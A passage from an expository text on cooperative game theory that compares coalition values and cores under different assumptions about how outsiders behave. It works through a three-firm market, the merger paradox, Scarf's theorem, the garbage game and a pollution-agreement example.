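The equilibrium version is well justified when an outsider's best action does not depend on what the coalition does. In Chander's example, a country acting alone always does best to emit 1/4, so it has no reason to change when the other two form a coalition and cut their emissions. The pair's value of 18 is therefore a sound prediction as well as easy to calculate. The same holds in Gromova and colleagues' pollution game, where each country's equilibrium emissions depend only on its own revenue and damage.

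Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a general class of such games, which they call separable. Each player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each player's action, so the others' actions can raise or lower a player's payoff but cannot change which of its own actions is best. This applies to outsiders who act separately, but if two of Chander's countries are outsiders and cooperate, they each cut their emissions from 1/4 to 1/16, and the third country earns 27 instead of 0.

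The agreement version is more useful when outsiders cannot respond quickly or do not know that anything has changed. Gromova and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect outsiders to keep to a cooperative plan while a coalition maximises its own payoff. That objection is fair if the outsiders know what the coalition is doing, but if A secretly doubles its output, B and C see only that the price has fallen from 6 to 4, and they may blame weak demand.

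A's gain depends on how long this lasts. Suppose the agreement runs for twelve months and earns each firm 12 a month, and B and C take k months to discover the cheating. After that, all three go back to making 3 units each and earn 9 a month. A earns 16k + 9(12 − k) by cheating and 144 by keeping the agreement, so cheating pays only if k is at least 6. The fixed-action value of 16 correctly describes A's profit in the first month but overstates A's incentive to cheat if B and C check the output figures every quarter.

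### Two meanings of "delta"

Reddy and Zaccour call the equilibrium version the "delta" characteristic function, to continue the series alpha, beta and gamma, but the letter already had another use. Ray and Vohra link the "delta-stability" in Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983) to the assumption that players left behind by a coalition stay together. Chakrabarti and colleagues use "delta" for a value based on this assumption, in which the outsiders form one coalition and choose their best joint reply.

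The two values can differ in either direction. In the three-firm market, Reddy and Zaccour's delta is 20.25 for a pair and 9 for a single firm, while the delta with united outsiders is 16 for both. Specialists such as Chakrabarti and colleagues have mixed the two up. They credit Reddy and Zaccour with studying the core for united outsiders who respond, but Reddy and Zaccour's theorem is about outsiders who stay at their equilibrium actions. A result about "delta" is safe to use only after checking whether its definition lets the outsiders respond.

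## Values from Nash equilibrium between the coalition and outsiders

If A and B form a coalition and cut their output, C has a reason to produce more, and A and B then have a reason to adjust again. A value based on Nash equilibrium assumes that these adjustments have ended. The coalition and the outsiders each do the best they can given what the other side is doing, so the outsiders are neither hostile nor committed to their old plans.

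### Separate and united outsiders

As before, let p be a joint plan of coalition S, r a combination of strategies for the outsiders, and U(p, r) the total payoff of S. Suppose first that each outsider acts alone. The plans p* and r* form an equilibrium if

U(p*, r*) ≥ U(p, r*) for every joint plan p of S, and

uⱼ(p*, r*) ≥ uⱼ(p*, tⱼ, r*₋ⱼ) for every outsider j and every strategy tⱼ,

where r*₋ⱼ stands for the strategies of the outsiders other than j. The Nash value with separate outsiders, or gamma value, is what S earns in this equilibrium:

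vγ(S) = U(p*, r*).

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens introduced this value in the 1990s in a model of pollution. *Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander, 2010) extends it to strategic games in general.

Now suppose that the outsiders act as one coalition and maximise their own total payoff, W(p, r). The first condition stays the same, and a single condition for the outsiders as a group replaces the second:

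W(p*, r*) ≥ W(p*, r) for every joint plan r of the outsiders.

The Nash value with united outsiders is again U(p*, r*), but the equilibrium is usually different. The two values are equal when there is only one outsider. For a coalition of one player, the value with separate outsiders is the player's payoff in the ordinary equilibrium of the game.

In the alpha and beta values, one side moves first and the other replies. Here both sides choose at the same time, and any loss the outsiders cause is a side effect of pursuing their own goals. Chander describes this as noncooperation but not "war", and proves that the gamma value is never below the beta value. This is because, as with the fixed-action value, hostile outsiders could also have chosen r*. The same argument works for united outsiders.

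In a zero-sum game, united outsiders who maximise their own total also minimise the coalition's, so the Nash value with united outsiders equals von Neumann and Morgenstern's v(S). The 1944 definition can therefore be extended to other games by assuming either that outsiders minimise the coalition's total, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, or that they maximise their own payoffs, as in the Nash value.

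### Whether a broken group dissolves

Ray and Vohra relate the choice between separate and united outsiders to two notions of stability in Hart and Kurz. Under gamma-stability, a group that loses members dissolves into single players, while under delta-stability, mentioned above, the remaining members stay together.

Both rules can be modeled as games in which each player names the coalition he wants. Under the dissolving rule, a coalition forms only if every player in it names it. Under the other rule, players who name the same coalition form a group even if someone in it named a different one. If A, B and C all name the grand coalition, it forms under both rules. If A switches to naming only himself, B and C each end up alone under the dissolving rule but remain a pair under the other.

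These rules affect only the group that has lost members. Suppose five players form the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and player 1 leaves the first group. Under the dissolving rule, players 2 and 3 separate but players 4 and 5 stay together, whereas under the gamma value all four act alone. The difference disappears when a coalition leaves the grand coalition, because all the outsiders then belong to the group that lost members.

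The gamma value does not date from 1944, although Abe and Funaki trace the dissolving rule to von Neumann and Morgenstern and say that Hart and Kurz revisited it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used such a rule in the game they constructed to produce a given characteristic function. There, it determines which coalitions form once the players have made their choices, whereas the worst-case value lets the outsiders coordinate against a coalition.

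A rule about how outsiders group themselves does not determine how they will act. Outsiders who have separated could still be hostile to the coalition, carry on as before, or pursue their own interests. The gamma value assumes that outsiders separate and that each pursues its own interest.

### The three-firm market

Suppose A and B act as a coalition and make q units in total, while C makes c units. The coalition's best reply is q = (12 − c)/2, and C's is c = (12 − q)/2. Both conditions hold when q = c = 4. The price is then 4, so A and B together earn 16, and C also earns 16. Since C is the only outsider, the pair is worth 16 under both Nash definitions.

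If A acts alone and faces B and C separately, each makes 3 units in the ordinary equilibrium, and A is worth 9. If B and C act as a coalition, the market again has two sellers. A makes 4 units, B and C make 4 between them, and A is worth 16. B and C cut their joint output from 6 units to 4 for their own benefit, but A gains from the higher price without cutting its own output.

| Coalition | Worst case | Outsiders stay at 3 units each | Nash value, separate outsiders | Nash value, united outsiders |
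|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Two firms | 0 | 20.25 | 16 | 16 |
| All three | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Unlike the worst-case value, the Nash values do not depend on extreme actions that no firm would want to take. A limit of 4 units per firm raised the worst-case value of a pair from 0 to 16, but it does not change the last two columns, because no firm makes more than 4 units in these equilibria.

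However, the Nash values depend on what the outsiders want. Suppose C pays 3 to make each unit, while A and B still have no costs. C's best reply becomes (9 − q)/2, and in equilibrium A and B make 5 units and C makes 2. The price is 5, so A and B now earn 25 instead of 16, although their own costs and the market demand haven't changed. They have to know C's costs to calculate this value. Their worst-case value is still 0, since C can still flood the market.

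### Why a merger can lose money

A and B are worth 9 each when they act separately, but only 16 as a pair. Since 16 is less than 9 + 9, the gamma value is not superadditive in this market.

C's expansion explains the loss. As shown earlier, C would respond to the pair's cut to 4.5 units by making 3.75. A and B would then cut back to 4.125, and C would increase its output again, until each side made 4 units. A and B have then cut their joint output by a third, while C has raised its output by a third and its profit from 9 to 16.

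The usual argument for superadditivity is that a merged coalition can copy what its parts did, but that does not help here. A and B could still make 6 units, but they would earn 18 only if C went back to making 3. If they made 6 while C made 4, the price would be 2 and they would earn 12, so their best choice is to make 4. Their agreement binds them to each other, but C has no reason to expect them to make 6 because it knows they would want to cut output. If they could publicly commit to 6 units before C chose its output, C would make 3 and they would earn 18. No other commitment would earn them more, so even then they would only break even on the merger.

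The economists Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds analysed this effect in 1983, and it became known as the merger paradox. In a market like this one, with identical firms and a price that falls steadily with output, a merger that includes less than 80 per cent of the firms lowers its members' combined profit. In a market of ten firms, eight earn about 9.5 in total when everyone acts separately, but only 9 after merging, because the market then has three sellers. If nine merge, their total rises from about 10.7 to 16.

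Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, distinguishes superadditivity from cohesiveness, which requires only that the grand coalition earn at least as much as all the players earn in total under any other grouping. The three-firm market is cohesive, since 36 exceeds both the 32 that two sellers earn in total and the 27 that three earn. Every game in which players can make joint plans and side payments is cohesive, because the grand coalition can copy what its parts would do and has no outsiders who might react.

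Mergers do not always provoke a damaging response. Chan also considers firms that have different costs and compete on price. Suppose customers buy 12 − p units at price p, and each unit costs A 1, B 2 and C 3 to make. On its own, A can charge just enough to keep B out. At a price of 2 it sells 10 units and earns 10. If A and B merge, they only have to keep C out, so they can charge 3, sell 9 units at A's lower cost and earn 18. A and C together earn 10, all three earn 30.25, and any coalition without A earns nothing. No merger loses money here. The two Nash values are also equal, because only the cheapest outsider limits the price, whether or not it has merged with the other outsiders.

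### Missing and multiple equilibria

A Nash value exists only if the coalition and the outsiders have an equilibrium. In the price example, if customers split their purchases when A and B both charge 2, A would like to charge slightly less than 2. But there is no highest price below 2, so A can always do a little better by moving closer to 2. Chan avoids this problem by assuming that a firm does not produce when the price only equals its cost, which lets A charge exactly 2 and keep all the customers.

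Each coalition acts as a single player, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if every player has finitely many strategies and coalitions can randomise over their joint plans. For games with a continuous range of choices, Chander shows that an equilibrium exists when each player's strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set, and each payoff is continuous and concave in all the players' strategies together. Concavity means, roughly, that a plan midway between two others gives at least the average of their payoffs. Concavity in each player's own strategy is not enough, because a coalition changes several strategies at once.

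These conditions are stronger than necessary. The three-firm market does not satisfy them, although Chander says that oligopoly does. Suppose that C makes nothing. A earns 7 when A makes 1 unit and B makes 4, and 27 when A makes 3 and B makes none. Halfway between these plans, A and B make 2 each and A earns 16, less than the average of 17. The equilibria still exist because a coalition's total profit depends only on its joint output and has a single peak whenever the outsiders produce little enough for the coalition to earn a profit.

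A game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs. If A and B make 12 units and C makes 12, the price is zero and neither side can gain by changing its output. The coalition of A and B could therefore be worth 0 or 16. As with the two-firm market, even a small production cost would remove the zero-price equilibrium, but other games have several plausible equilibria.

Chander's rule is to choose the equilibrium that gives the coalition the most. Kóczy, in *The Core in Normal Form Games*, finds a "hidden optimism" in this, since a coalition might leave an agreement hoping for an equilibrium that never occurs. The rule can also make the values inconsistent. Suppose two firms choose between two technical standards. If both choose the first, firm 1 earns 3 and firm 2 earns 1. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything.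 Under the rule, each firm has a value of 3, although the two can never earn more than 4 together. Using the worse of the two equilibria for each firm would instead give each a value of 1.

Chan treats a coalition's value as well defined only if all equilibria give the same payoffs. This avoids an arbitrary choice but leaves some games with no Nash value.

### One equilibrium for every grouping

In the market, a firm that acts alone is worth 9 or 16, depending on whether the other two stay together. Ray and Vohra call working out how the outsiders will organise themselves the "prediction problem". A partition function gives a coalition's value for every way the outsiders could organise themselves. When the function is built from Nash play, each coalition in a partition P of the players acts as a single player, and v(S, P) is what S earns in the resulting equilibrium.

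| Partition | Value of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three firms together | 36 | 36 |
| A pair and a single firm | 16 | 32 |
| Three single firms | 9 | 27 |

The gamma value of S is the entry for the partition in which everyone outside S is alone, and the value with united outsiders is the entry for the partition that consists of S and N∖S. Abe and Funaki point out that in a Cournot market like this one, a coalition's value depends only on the number of coalitions. With m coalitions, each earns 144/(m + 1)², however many firms it contains. Most games have no such simplification, and the number of partitions grows from 5 with three players to 115,975 with ten.

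Chander and Tulkens justified assuming that outsiders act separately as a form of caution. If a coalition benefits when outsiders merge, the worst grouping it can face is all of them acting alone. Chander calls this "pessimism of a different sort", because it concerns how the outsiders group themselves and not what they do to the coalition. If mergers hurt the coalition, caution means assuming that the outsiders unite. A firm in the three-firm market can therefore count on 9 if it is sure that the others will pursue their own profit but does not know whether they will cooperate.

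### Working out how the outsiders will group

Caution is unnecessary if the coalition can work out which grouping the outsiders would choose. Ray and Vohra's 1997 theory of equilibrium binding agreements does this by reasoning backwards from the finest partition, assuming that coalitions can break up but not merge again. In the three-firm market, the steps are as follows:

1. If all three firms are alone, nobody can break up any further. Each earns 9.
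2. Suppose that B and C form a pair and A is alone. The pair earns 16, so at least one of its members receives no more than 8. That firm can leave and earn 9, and the pair breaks up.
3. Suppose that all three are together and A considers leaving. B and C would at first remain a pair, which would give A 16. But A can foresee step 2, so it should expect only 9.

B and C would earn 18 by separating and only 16 by staying together. The firm that leaves would lose 7 if they separated, but it cannot keep them together.

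Huang and Sjöström (2003), in *Consistent solutions for cooperative games with externalities*, proposed another kind of backward reasoning, which leads to what they call the recursive core. Their idea is that once a coalition S has formed, the outsiders face a smaller version of the original problem, and S should expect them to solve it in the same way. Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, set out the full definition:

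1. If only one player remains, that player forms a coalition alone, and the partition function gives the payoff.
2. Suppose one already has predictions for every smaller group of remaining players. Now take a larger group R, and treat the grouping of everyone else as fixed. The worth of a smaller coalition T within R is what T would earn if the rest of R responded as predicted. If several responses are possible, T counts on the one that gives it the least. The worth of R itself is what it earns by staying together.
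3. The prediction for R consists of every grouping and division of payoffs that gives each coalition within R at least its worth.

Suppose A has left, so that R consists of B and C. Each is worth 9 on its own, since if one leaves, the other is alone too. Their joint profit of 16 is too small to give each of them 9, so the only prediction is that they separate. A is therefore worth 9, as in Ray and Vohra's theory.

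The two theories differ when A and B leave together. Huang and Sjöström treat a coalition's agreement as binding even when all its members would prefer to separate, so A and B earn 16. Ray and Vohra allow them to separate, in which case they earn 18 in total.

The gamma value also happens to be 9 for a single firm, but backward reasoning does not always predict that outsiders will separate. Chander discusses an example from the economist Eric Maskin with three players, *a*, *b* and *c*. All three together are worth 24. The pair *a* and *b* is worth 12, *a* and *c* 13, and *b* and *c* 14. The player left out of a pair earns 9, but when all three are alone, they earn nothing. If *a* leaves, *b* and *c* can share 14 by staying together and would get nothing by separating. If no further mergers are possible, *a* should therefore expect 9, the value with united outsiders, rather than the gamma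 value of 0.

In Maskin's model of bargaining, where players can commit to staying out of coalitions, this makes it attractive for *a* to let the others cooperate. Since *a* gets 9 by staying out, *a* would offer *c* at most 13 − 9 = 4 to form a coalition. By offering slightly more, *b* can attract *c* and keep nearly 10. The players then earn 9 + 14 = 23 in total, although all three together could have earned 24.

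The number of players can also change the prediction. With six firms instead of three, if one leaves, the other five earn 16 together but only about 14.7 if they all separate. Huang and Sjöström's definition allows two predictions: the five stay together, or they split into a group of three and a pair. The firm that left earns 16 in the first case and 9 in the second, so its cautious value is 9. Its gamma value is only about 2.9, because that value is calculated as if all six firms were alone.

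### If the groups can merge again

Chander defends the assumption that outsiders separate, even when they would earn more together, by allowing coalitions to merge again. Suppose that in Maskin's example *a* leaves, and *b* and *c* respond by separating. All three then earn nothing, so they have a strong reason to return to the grand coalition. If they then share the 24 equally, *b* and *c* receive 16 between them, more than the 14 they would have earned as a pair. Separating therefore benefits *b* and *c* if they expect it to bring *a* back.

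Chander models this as a game that the players repeat until a coalition forms. If the core based on gamma values is not empty, there is an equilibrium in which the grand coalition forms and the other two players refuse to cooperate whenever one leaves.

The argument is less convincing if *b* and *c* cannot be sure that everyone will return. Once all three are alone, *a* might again wait for the other two to form a pair, and they lose 14 in each period of waiting. Chander acknowledges that other groupings seem possible at that point, but argues that farsighted players would form only the grand coalition. An agreement can also settle the matter in advance by making cooperation conditional on everyone taking part. One of Chander's examples is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which can come into force only if all current and potential nuclear powers join.

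### When there is no prediction

If the recursive core is empty for the remaining players, the coalition that left has no value under Huang and Sjöström's definition. Suppose that D leaves a group of four, and that A, B and C then divide a dollar by majority vote, a game whose core is empty, as shown earlier. D earns 5 if two of the others form a pair, 3 if they are all alone and 2 if they stay together. The definition doesn't determine which of these amounts is D's value.

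*A recursive core for partition function form games* (Kóczy, 2007) uses the core of the remaining game as the prediction if that core is not empty. If it is empty, Kóczy allows any grouping but still requires each group to play its best reply. This leads to two versions of the core. A pessimistic coalition leaves only if it would gain under every response that remains possible, and an optimistic one leaves if it would gain under at least one. D would therefore count on 2 in the pessimistic version and 5 in the optimistic one.

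Pessimism restores some of the caution of the worst-case value, but over fewer possibilities. The pessimistic coalition considers only responses in which the outsiders act in their own interest, and it considers every grouping of the outsiders only when the theory cannot narrow the groupings down.

Another approach is to model the negotiations themselves. In Montero's model, a randomly chosen player proposes a coalition and a division of its earnings, and the coalition forms if all its members accept. The remaining players then bargain in the same way. A coalition's expected payoff therefore depends on what the others will agree to after it forms, so no separate assumption about how they group is necessary. The result can depend on the bargaining rules. Montero finds that choosing the proposer at random tends to favour the proposer, whereas letting whoever rejects an offer make the next one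 tends to favour responders.

### Which partition functions Nash play can produce

Every superadditive characteristic function gives the worst-case coalition values of some game. Chan asks whether, for a given partition function, there is also a strategic game whose Nash equilibria produce exactly its values.

The construction gives each player one strategy for every coalition that he could join. A simple case has two players who earn nothing alone and 4 together. Each player names either himself or the pair, and the payoffs are as follows:

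| Player 1 names | Player 2 names himself | Player 2 names the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0, 0 | 3, −4 |
| The pair | −4, 3 | 2, 2 |

If the players act separately, each does better by naming himself, whatever the other does, so both earn 0. If they form a coalition, their best plan is for both to name the pair, which earns them 4. The same principle applies with more players. A player who names a coalition incurs a large penalty if its other members do not name it, so each coalition has one plan that is best whatever everyone else does. When all the coalitions in a partition use these plans, each earns the value that the partition function assigns to it.

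Chan states four results:

- Nash equilibrium can produce any partition function that is strictly superadditive, meaning that every merger of two coalitions earns more than they earned apart.
- The same is true under rationalizability, a weaker assumption that rules out only strategies no player could reasonably expect to be best.
- Nash equilibrium can also produce any characteristic function that is superadditive in the ordinary sense, where a merger may just break even.
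- For partition functions that are superadditive in the ordinary sense, Chan uses trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires strategies to remain best when the other players have a small chance of making mistakes.

The results for partition functions need a slightly stronger condition than Chan gives. In an example from Montero, three players earn 3 each when they are alone. If two of them merge, they earn 7 and the third earns nothing, and all three together earn 8. Every merger of two coalitions is profitable, since 7 is more than 3 + 3 and 8 is more than 7 + 0. But no strategic game can produce these values, because the grand coalition could earn 9 by copying the strategies the players use when they are alone. Chan's proof assumes that mergers of several coalitions at once are also profitable. Montero calls this property full cohesiveness, and Chan's construction works for partition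 functions that have it. The result for characteristic functions needs no correction, because superadditivity and full cohesiveness are equivalent when there are no externalities.

These values need not be superadditive either. Chan regards superadditivity as a minimal property, arguing that a merged coalition can repeat what its members did before. But outsiders may act differently after the merger, even if their grouping stays the same. Chan's own formula for firms that compete on quantity violates superadditivity when three firms have nearly equal costs. It gives two of them less as a pair than they earn separately, just as A and B earn 16 together and 18 apart.

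## Which agreements are stable under each definition

The core contains the divisions of the grand coalition's total that give every coalition at least its value. A definition that assigns coalitions higher values makes this test stricter, so it can remove divisions from the core but cannot add any.

### Why the worst-case core is the largest

The fixed-action value and the two Nash values have the same form. Each starts from some plan r̂ for the outsiders and gives a coalition S the payoff from its best reply. In the fixed-action value, r̂ is what the outsiders were already doing, and in the Nash values it is what they do in equilibrium. For any value v of this form,

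v(S) = maxₚ U(p, r̂) ≥ minᵣ maxₚ U(p, r) = vβ(S) ≥ vα(S).

The first inequality holds because hostile outsiders could also choose r̂, so their most harmful plan leaves S with no more than r̂ does. The second is the inequality Apt proved between the beta and alpha values.

Suppose a division x is in the core based on v. Then every coalition S receives x(S) ≥ v(S) ≥ vα(S). The division also distributes v(N), which is the same under every rule because the grand coalition has no outsiders. So x is also in the worst-case core, which therefore contains the core under every rule of this form. The beta-core lies between the two.

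If the worst-case core is empty, all the others are too, so there is no need to argue about how outsiders would behave. If it is not empty, the others may still be empty.

The proof requires S to make its best reply. Under the eta function, S instead follows the grand coalition's plan, so its value can fall below what it could guarantee itself. A core based on that function may therefore include divisions that the worst-case core excludes.

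### The cores of the three-firm market

The table below lists the values found earlier for the three-firm market and the core that follows from them. The firms have 36 to divide.

| Assumption about outsiders | One firm | Two firms | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do their worst | 0 | 0 | Every split without a negative share |
| Each pursues its own interest separately | 9 | 16 | Each firm gets at least 9 |
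| They stay at 3 units each | 9 | 20.25 | Each firm gets between 9 and 15.75 |
| They unite and pursue their joint interest | 16 | 16 | Empty |
| They stay at the agreed 2 units each | 16 | 25 | Empty |

If outsiders act separately, the condition for pairs adds no restriction, because two firms that get at least 9 each already have at least 18 together, more than the required 16. If outsiders stay at their equilibrium output, any two firms must together receive at least 20.25 of the total of 36, so no firm can receive more than 15.75.

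The second and third cores are small compared with the first. The splits with no negative share form a triangle. The core with separate outsiders covers a sixteenth of its area, and the core with outsiders at 3 units covers about 5 per cent.

The split that gives 2 to one firm and 17 to each of the others is stable only under the worst-case assumption. An equal split of 12 each is stable under the first three definitions. The second and third definitions give different results for a split of 18 for A and 9 each for B and C. Together, B and C receive 18, and they would earn 20.25 by leaving if A kept making 3 units. But A would respond by making more, and once everyone had adjusted, B and C would earn only 16. The split is therefore unstable under the fixed-action definition, even though B and C would have no reason to break it if they expected A to react.

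In the fourth row, a firm that leaves expects to earn 16 because the other two remain a cartel. Three firms cannot all receive 16 out of 36, so under every agreement some firm wants to leave. This conclusion depends on the other two staying together for a total of 16 when they could earn a total of 18 apart. The last row describes the temptation to cheat in secret. Its core is empty however the firms divide the 6 units, because at least one firm can always gain by changing its output alone, though only until the others notice.

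### Scarf's theorem

The worst-case core of this market is not empty, but the core is empty when a majority vote decides how to divide a dollar, and the worst-case values in that game are realistic. Even the most cautious definition therefore does not guarantee that a stable agreement exists when side payments are allowed. Scarf's *On the Existence of a Cooperative Solution* (1971) proves that this definition does guarantee one for a large class of games without side payments.

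Without side payments, the alpha-core consists of the outcomes that no coalition can block. A coalition blocks an outcome if it has one joint plan that makes every member better off whatever the outsiders do. Scarf's theorem states that the alpha-core is not empty if the game meets three conditions:

- Each player's strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convex means that any strategy between two available strategies is also available.
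- Each player's payoff changes continuously with everyone's strategies.
- Each player's payoff is quasi-concave in everyone's strategies together. A plan that lies between two others must give the player at least as much as the worse of the two.

The three-firm market meets these conditions, although profits there are not concave. In the earlier example, A earns 7 under one plan, 27 under another and 16 halfway between them. Concavity fails because 16 is less than 17, the average of 7 and 27, but quasi-concavity requires only that the halfway profit be at least 7.

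The proof uses what game theorists call balancedness. Give each coalition in some collection a weight, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. With three players, for example, each of the three pairs can have a weight of ½. A game is balanced if the following holds for every such collection: whenever each coalition in it can guarantee its members certain payoffs, the grand coalition can give those same payoffs to everyone at once. Scarf had shown in 1967 that a balanced game has a non-empty core, so it remained to show that the three conditions make a game balanced. For the three pairs, the argument runs as follows:

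1. Suppose that each pair has a plan that guarantees player 1 the amount u₁, player 2 the amount u₂ and player 3 the amount u₃, whenever that player is a member. Every player then has two strategies, one from each pair's plan. Let everyone play the strategy halfway between their two.
2. This combined plan lies halfway between two situations. In one, players 1 and 2 carry out their plan, while player 3 uses the strategy from the plan with player 2. In the other, players 1 and 3 carry out theirs, while player 2 uses the strategy from the plan with player 3.
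3. Player 1 gets at least u₁ in both situations, because the plan of each pair guarantees it whatever the third player does.
4. By quasi-concavity, player 1 also gets at least u₁ halfway between them. The same reasoning applies to players 2 and 3, so the grand coalition can give everyone their amount.

Other collections need different weights, but the argument is the same. Step 3 works only because each pair has a single plan that is good whatever the third player does. Under the beta definition, a pair's plan may depend on the third player's choice, so the step fails. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, credit Scarf with showing that examples of an empty beta-core are easy to construct.

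### Weaker conditions for the same result

Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis use Scarf's decomposition in step 2 to prove a more general theorem, in which players do not need a payoff function. For example, a player might be a three-member committee that prefers one plan to another only if the chair and at least one other member do. This committee may prefer a first plan to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third. A player might also be someone who prefers one uncertain plan to another only if it is better under every probability estimate they take seriously, so they cannot rank some pairs of plans. Instead of quasi-concavity, the theorem requires that no plan be a mixture of plans that the player strictly prefers to it. Atsushi Kajii proved a similar result in 1992, but only under a restriction that excludes many infinite-dimensional problems, such as those where a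 plan specifies an action for each of infinitely many contingencies. The new theorem removes this restriction.

It also establishes a smaller core by limiting what outsiders can do. In the paper's example, three people each own one unit of a good, and a person's payoff is their own consumption minus the larger of the other two's consumption. An allocation that gives nothing to person 1 and 1.5 units to each of the others leaves person 1 with a payoff of −1.5. He could instead withdraw and consume his own unit. In the version of the alpha-core that Kajii used, he must allow for the others consuming 3 units each, which would give him −2, so he cannot block the allocation. The others could not actually consume that much, because the economy contains only 3 units and one of them is his.

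Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis allow each outsider only what that person could obtain in some coalition smaller than the grand coalition. In the example this is 2 units, the endowment of a pair. Person 1 can now guarantee himself 1 − 2 = −1, which is better than −1.5, so he blocks the allocation. The allocation that gives each person one unit remains in this smaller core.

An even stricter version lets the outsiders use only what they jointly own. This excludes more allocations, including the one that gives person 1 half a unit and the others 1.25 each. Persons 1 and 2 could leave and consume 0.75 and 1.25. Person 3 could then consume no more than 1 unit, so persons 1 and 2 would both gain. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis report that with three people this core may be empty even in an ordinary exchange economy. Their own definition discards many of the impossible threats but still ensures that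 at least one allocation is stable.

The convexity condition is harder to satisfy than it looks when players randomise. Suppose three players each name one of the others, and two players who name each other form a couple. In each couple, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1. Player 1 gets the larger amount when paired with player 2, player 2 when paired with player 3, and player 3 when paired with player 1. Anyone not in a couple gets nothing.

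The alpha-core is empty. No couple is stable, because if 1 and 2 are together, for instance, players 2 and 3 can form a couple and get 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. If no couple is certain to form, everyone averages less than 2, so two players can both gain by forming a couple unless the one who would get 1 in it already averages at least 1. All three players must therefore average at least 1, which is possible only if each couple forms exactly a third of the time. Players who randomise independently cannot arrange this, because they can rule out the case where no couple forms only by making one of the couples impossible.

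This game is a counterexample to one of the two applications in the 2025 paper, the claim that the alpha-core is non-empty when players choose random strategies. The proof assumes that a player's average payoff is linear in all players' probabilities jointly, which is false when players choose independently. The game does not contradict the general theorem because it does not meet the theorem's convexity condition.

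### The garbage game

Side payments strengthen coalitions and can leave the worst-case core empty even in games that satisfy all of Scarf's conditions. In *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, Shapley and Shubik (1969) used a game about garbage to study whether a core exists when people affect one another. In Nakayama's description of the game, nobody can prevent others from dumping garbage in their garden.

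Suppose three neighbours have one bag of garbage each, and every bag that ends up in a person's garden lowers that person's payoff by 1. A person alone can get rid of his own bag but may receive the other two, so his value is −2. A pair can dump both its bags on the third neighbour, who can dump one on them, so the pair's value is −1. All three together have nowhere else to put the garbage, so their value is −3.

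In a core division, each pair must receive at least −1. Since the total is −3, the third neighbour can then receive at most −3 − (−1) = −2. The same limit applies to each neighbour, so together they would receive at most −6. But the total is −3, so no division satisfies every pair, and the core is empty. For example, if everyone keeps their own bag, any two neighbours receive −2 between them, but they can guarantee themselves −1 by dumping on the third.

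Without side payments, the same outcome of −1 each is stable. If two neighbours dump their bags on the third, only one bag will come back, but they don't know which of them will get it. Either could still end up with −1, so they have no plan that makes both better off whatever the third does. This agrees with Scarf's theorem, which applies if people can divide a bag among several gardens. With side payments, the pair can agree to split the cost of whatever arrives, which guarantees each of them −½.

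The agreement has to depend on where the bag lands, because a fixed payment between the neighbours would raise one guarantee and lower the other by the same amount. Scarf's proof fails at the same point when side payments are allowed, because step 3 needs a joint plan that protects each member individually, and the pair's plan protects only their total.

The pair is worth −1 against a self-interested outsider as well as a hostile one. A self-interested third neighbour dumps his bag on the pair because his only other choice is to keep it in his own garden.

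Nakayama also considers a variation in which any group can fence its gardens against outside garbage at a total cost of *c*, which is less than 1. The outsiders can fence their gardens too, so a coalition can no longer count on getting rid of its own garbage. A single neighbour can guarantee himself −1 − *c* by fencing, and a pair can guarantee itself −2 − *c*. If each neighbour gets −1, every coalition now gets at least its value, so the core is no longer empty. The possibility of fencing makes this agreement stable without anyone having to build a fence.

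### Three countries and their emissions

The worst-case core is empty in the garbage game, but in Chander's pollution example, introduced with the fixed-action values, it excludes only wasteful agreements. The payoffs below are in the original units, not scaled by 72 as they were earlier.

| Countries that cooperate | Each cooperating country | Each country outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
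| Two | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| All three | 1/3 | – | 1 |

As Chander remarks, in the worst case an outsider emits without limit, so a coalition cannot guarantee itself any amount. The worst-case core therefore contains every division of the total of 1, including one that gives −100 to one country and 50.5 to each of the others. Even with a limit of 1 unit on each country's emissions, a single country would be worth −1.5 and a pair −1.25, so the core would still contain divisions that leave a country far below the 0 it gets without an agreement.

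With separate outsiders, a single country is worth 0 and a pair is worth 1/4. The core then gives each country between 0 and 3/4, and an equal split of 1/3 each is well inside it. With united outsiders, a single country is worth 3/8. Three times 3/8 is more than 1, so the core is empty.

### The theorem of Chander and Tulkens

Chander and Tulkens proved in 1997 that the core with separate outsiders is never empty in a general model of this kind. Each country's output rises with its own emissions, but by less and less. Each country also suffers from total emissions, and the harm from an extra unit stays the same or grows as the total rises. A further condition ensures that every country's best level of emissions is positive but limited. Under these assumptions, some division of the maximum total payoff gives every coalition smaller than the grand coalition more than its gamma value.

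For identical countries, an argument that Chander uses elsewhere in the same paper gives a short proof that an equal split works:

1. Suppose that a coalition of several countries has formed and everyone else acts separately. A member takes into account the harm its emissions do to the other members, while an outsider counts only the harm to itself. Members therefore emit less than outsiders.
2. Every country suffers the same damage, because damage depends on total emissions. A member produces less than an outsider, so its payoff is lower. In the example, a member of a pair gets 1/8 and the outsider gets 3/8.
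3. The members' average payoff is thus below the average for all countries. That average is itself below what each country would get under full agreement, because only full agreement maximises the total. In the example, the average is 5/24, compared with 1/3.
4. The coalition therefore earns less than an equal split would give its members. If the coalition is a single country, all countries earn the same in the ordinary equilibrium, and the comparison in step 3 gives the same result.

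If the countries differ, the agreement may need side payments. A country barely harmed by pollution would lose by cutting its emissions, so the others would have to compensate it for joining. Chander and Tulkens's proof covers this case by specifying both the emissions and the payments.

Under the theorem, full cooperation looks stable only if a coalition that leaves expects the remaining countries to separate. In the three-country example, an equal split gives each country 1/3, but a country that leaves can earn 3/8 if the other two stay together.

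### Would the remaining pair break up?

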